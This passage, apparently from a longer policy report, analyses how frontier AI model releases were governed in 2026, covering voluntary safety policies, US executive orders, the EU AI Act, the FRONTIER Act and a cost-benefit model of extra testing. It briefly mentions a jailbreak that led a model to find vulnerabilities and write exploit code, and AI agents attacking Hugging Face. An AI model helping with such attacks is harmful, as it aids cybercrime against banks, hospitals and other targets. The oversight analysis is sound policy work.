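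Anthropic relies more on written argument. In February, Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. The company now writes risk reports that explain how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Anthropic can also state in a report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead.

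Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for one company, because withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' models to justify releasing its own, and none has a reason to stop first. The total risk could then grow a great deal, even though each release seemed to add very little.

Outside testers usually can't veto a release. Under Anthropic's policy, a third party must review a report if the model is "highly capable" and the company has redacted a lot of the report. GovAI calls "highly capable" a very high bar. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate rules on when reviewers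 get access and what their reviews contain. The reviewers give an opinion on the report, but Anthropic decides whether to release the model. When Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it had too little time, Anthropic released the model anyway.

These frameworks set no threshold for liability. It affects the release decision only if managers or their lawyers consider it when they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

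### Between release and refusal

A developer that gets a worrying result usually has several options between full release and none. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

| Option | Example from 2026 | What it gains | Main drawback |
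|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Anthropic's pause on general releases | Time for tests and repairs | Everyone waits, including people who would use the model to prevent harm |
| Restricted access | Mythos 5, for trusted partners only | Useful work with fewer possible attackers | The company chooses who benefits |
| Stronger safeguards | Fable 5's filters | Wide access to most abilities | The filters block some legitimate work |
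| Staged release | GPT-5.6, first for a small group | Problems can appear while few people are exposed | Trusted customers don't behave like attackers |

Developers can combine safeguards with restricted access, as Anthropic did with strong safeguards for Fable 5 and restricted access to Mythos 5. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's hacking safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

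A staged release is better at revealing accidents than misuse. OpenAI wanted to learn from GPT-5.6's first users whether the model's safeguards interfered with normal work, which a few trusted companies can judge well. But those companies are unlikely to spend weeks trying to jailbreak the model, so a preview limited to them provides little evidence of what criminals will manage to do with it.

All four options depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or close an account the same day. If it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies people make. A developer should therefore want stronger evidence before publishing weights than before offering the same model through an interface.

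Internal use of a model can begin before any release test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran mainly on an internal prototype, so even a perfect check on release would not have stopped them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to release it to the public. It made this decision because the model could expose weaknesses in computer systems, including those of banks, governments and hospitals, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). No law required the decision, and no outside tester had the power to impose it.

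The evidence was of the most reliable kind because the model had demonstrated its ability by finding real flaws. It was harder to decide who should have that ability first, since a bank can use the model to find and repair a flaw that a criminal could use it to find and exploit. Anthropic gave a head start to selected organisations that would use the model for defence.

By late June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a benchmark of software attacks while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had released Fable 5, with its filters, two weeks earlier. The benchmark result suggests that holding Mythos Preview back gave defenders a head start of perhaps two or three months, although one benchmark doesn't prove that two models are equally dangerous. That is enough time to repair many serious flaws, but probably not for a hospital with old equipment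 and a small technical staff.

The decision also shows how much depends on the developer. A company with less money, or one further behind its rivals, could have seen the same results and sold the model.

### A voluntary order and a recall

Concern about Mythos led President Trump to sign Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the arrangement covers, based on classified tests of hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would apparently fall outside it.

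The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Under its terms, a developer could wait 30 days and release the model whatever the government had found. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) interprets the order the same way, but notes that developers who did this could face legal and financial retaliation.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped a model that was already on sale. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

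Anthropic complied but disagreed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt essentially all new frontier releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If the tests were fair, this is a strong marginal-risk argument, because an attacker who can still use Haiku loses very little when Fable 5 is withdrawn.

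Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

An outside red-team finding therefore kept a frontier model off the market for almost three weeks. Before launch, UK AISI had found a jailbreak that sometimes got Fable 5 through several steps of an attack. That finding looks at least as serious, but it did not stop the release. The difference seems to have been who heard about each finding and how they reacted.

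Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. A shared scale would make it harder to stop one release over a minor finding and overlook a worse one in another. But the companies drafting it want to release models, so they may set the threshold for serious action too high.

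In the second intervention, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit a model before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing that it keeps the best tools from everyone, including defenders. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, Axios reported.

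Critics with different politics describe the result in similar terms. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary system of approval. Writers at Just Security point out that the president couldn't lawfully create a licensing system without a statute authorizing it. But a company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model has little reason to challenge the system in court.

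Secrecy makes this worse, because neither officials nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the detailed framework for these reviews was still unpublished in mid-October. Developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether a model passed easily or nearly failed. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a simple screening test, based on computing power or ability, so developers know whether the government will review their model.

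Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House also wanted American officials to test new models before UK AISI did. Anthropic apparently kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute for this reason, so the US review displaced testing that had repeatedly found what others missed.

### Can a bad result stop a release?

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Can a bad result stop a release? |
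|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Active and voluntary | No; CAISI can only inform the developer and other officials |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; detailed framework not public in mid-October | Not under the order itself, but the government has used other powers and requests |
| White House accord with six companies | Signed in September; first deadlines at the end of December | No |
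| EU Code of Practice | In use, backed by the AI Act | The developer promises to stop; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; not law | The assessor can't stop it, but the Secretary of Commerce could |

CAISI's agreements give government testers early access to models but no power over their launch. By June 2026, Anthropic had worked with US government testers for almost two years. Several companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed in May to give the federal government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The tests can still matter because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls. A developer that ignored a serious CAISI finding would be taking a risk, though no rule sets out how large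 that risk is.

In the one-page accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September, the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board review, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee's review by 31 January 2027. Outside experts inside the companies will be able to warn of dangers, which Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, identifies as the main advance on the 2023 promises. He also notes that the companies need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it helps create.

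Europe has a clearer chain of authority. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, companies that sign it promise to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. They also promise not to put a model on the market unless they judge its risks acceptable.

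The evaluator still can't block the launch, and the developer makes the first judgement. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models. It can demand information, run its own evaluation, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A bad result in an outside test could therefore lead to a recall, but only after officials had made their own assessment, and probably after the release. If the model's weights were public, a recall wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

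### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create the most detailed American system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors want one national standard instead of a different law in each state, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it isn't law by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

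The strictest duties would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The reports would cover the company's internal use of models as well as its releases. This improves on testing only at launch, although a developer may release several models in six months. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to file an extra report within seven days.

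A critical report would not by itself block a release. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to failures such as refusing access or not responding. A company that replied on time but declined to follow the recommendations might not owe a penalty. Under the bill, later regulations would set out when corrective action becomes compulsory.

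The power to stop a model belongs to the Secretary of Commerce. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack without real human oversight. The Secretary could then act in two stages:

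1. A provisional order could suspend development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. It could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence.
2. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with fresh findings. The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

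Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output, so a company couldn't avoid it by renaming a slightly altered model.

The bill would also limit the government by making these powers the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. To suspend Fable 5 on that ground, Commerce would have had to identify the danger in writing and let Anthropic respond. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Commerce would have struggled to identify such a danger. But officials could still try to use export controls for a different stated reason, so the bill wouldn't rule out a repeat of what happened in June.

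The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers to be transparent about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. That would probably include much of California's SB 53 and the audits Illinois will require from 2028. Developers would have one set of rules to follow, but states could no longer demand more if the federal system turned out to be weak.

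### Amodei's November plan

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI advances much faster than political institutions do. His plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would make both the law and developers adjust their speed. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

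The plan deals with danger earlier than most of the rules above because it would allow training to be blocked, before there is a model to release. The waiting period would also give testers more time. METR's study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, which would fit inside a 90-day wait, but METR had only 10 working days to test Opus 5.5. To block a training run, however, someone would have to judge it risky before it finished, using forecasts and tests of weaker models, which are much less certain evidence than a jailbreak or a working attack.

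Critics of regulation suspect large developers of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which is consistent with this suspicion but also with sincere worry. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by applying the costly duties only to the largest companies, as the FRONTIER Act does. It is harder to answer OpenAI's objection that waiting also harms people who would have used the model to protect themselves.

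Many safety advocates think Anthropic asks for too little. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web reported that advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. In an emergency that difference could matter more than any other detail, because a court might need weeks to understand the evidence.

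Anthropic has also slowed itself down slightly. In the same essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. A voluntary delay also puts a company at a disadvantage to its competitors, which is a good argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

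### One more month of tests

The invented model from earlier sections shows how such a rule could change a decision. After a clean red-team result, the model still has a 7% chance of a serious flaw that could cause a $20 billion accident. The expected harm is $140 million, of which the company expects to pay only $17.5 million.

Its managers can release the model now or spend another month testing it. The month would cost $50 million, including lost sales, and would catch half of such flaws, which the company would then repair. If p is the chance of a flaw and c is the share of flaws that the tests catch, the month is worth its cost to society when

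c × p × $2 billion > $50 million

The $2 billion is the expected harm from a model that has the flaw. With c at one half, the month is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 5%, so the 7% estimate justifies it. If an outside test had also come back clean, and its blind spots were independent of the red team's, the chance would be 2.9%, too low to justify the month.

| | Red team clean (7%) | Both checks clean (2.9%) |
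|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $140 million | $58 million |
| Harm the extra month would prevent | $70 million | $29 million |
| Cost of the month | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net result for society | Gain of $20 million | Loss of $21 million |
| Liability the company would avoid | $8.75 million | $3.6 million |
| Net result for the company | Loss of $41.25 million | Loss of $46.4 million |

At 7%, society would want the month's delay, but liability covers less than a fifth of its cost, so a company that cares only about money would release the model now. At 2.9%, society and the company would both prefer to release it now.

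The second result depends on the two checks having different blind spots. If the blind spots overlapped completely, the chance of a flaw would still be 7% and the month would be worthwhile. The managers would see the same two clean reports in either case.

| Result | What would reverse it, with everything else unchanged |
|---|---|
| At 7%, the month is worth its cost to society | The tests catch less than 36% of flaws, the possible accident costs less than about $14 billion, or the month costs more than $70 million |
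| At 2.9%, it isn't | The tests catch more than 86% of flaws, the possible accident costs more than about $34 billion, or the month costs less than $29 million |

The cost of repairs could also cancel the $20 million gain, but only if each repair cost more than about $570 million, because at 7% the extra tests would find a flaw 3.5% of the time.

More than one change is needed for avoided liability to cover the cost of the delay. If the company could pay the full $20 billion but victims won only half the time, a month of tests would save it $35 million under strict liability, which is still too little. Victims would also have to win at least 71% of the time. A negligence rule could give the company a stronger incentive to test, as long as a court treated the extra month as reasonable care. With $20 billion to lose, the company would avoid an expected payment of $70 million by running the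 tests, so it would wait. With only $5 billion to lose, it would avoid just $17.5 million and would release the model without waiting.

The FRONTIER Act might not change the decision either. Nobody has found a flaw, so the Secretary would have trouble showing an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO would ask whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and $1 billion in expected benefits easily outweighs $140 million in expected harm. Under that standard, the IVO can approve a release even when another month of tests would be worth more than it costs. A rule that fixed a minimum testing period would work better in this example, as long as breaking it cost the company more than the $41.25 million it would save by skipping the month.

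A fixed period would sometimes be wasteful, as it would be here at 2.9%, but a staged release could reduce the waste. Suppose that selling the model only to a small group of trusted customers during the extra month cut the cost of waiting to $25 million and exposed almost nobody else to the flaw. The tests would then be worthwhile even at 2.9%, because they would prevent $29 million of expected harm. The company would still avoid only $3.6 million in liability, so it would need some other reason to wait.
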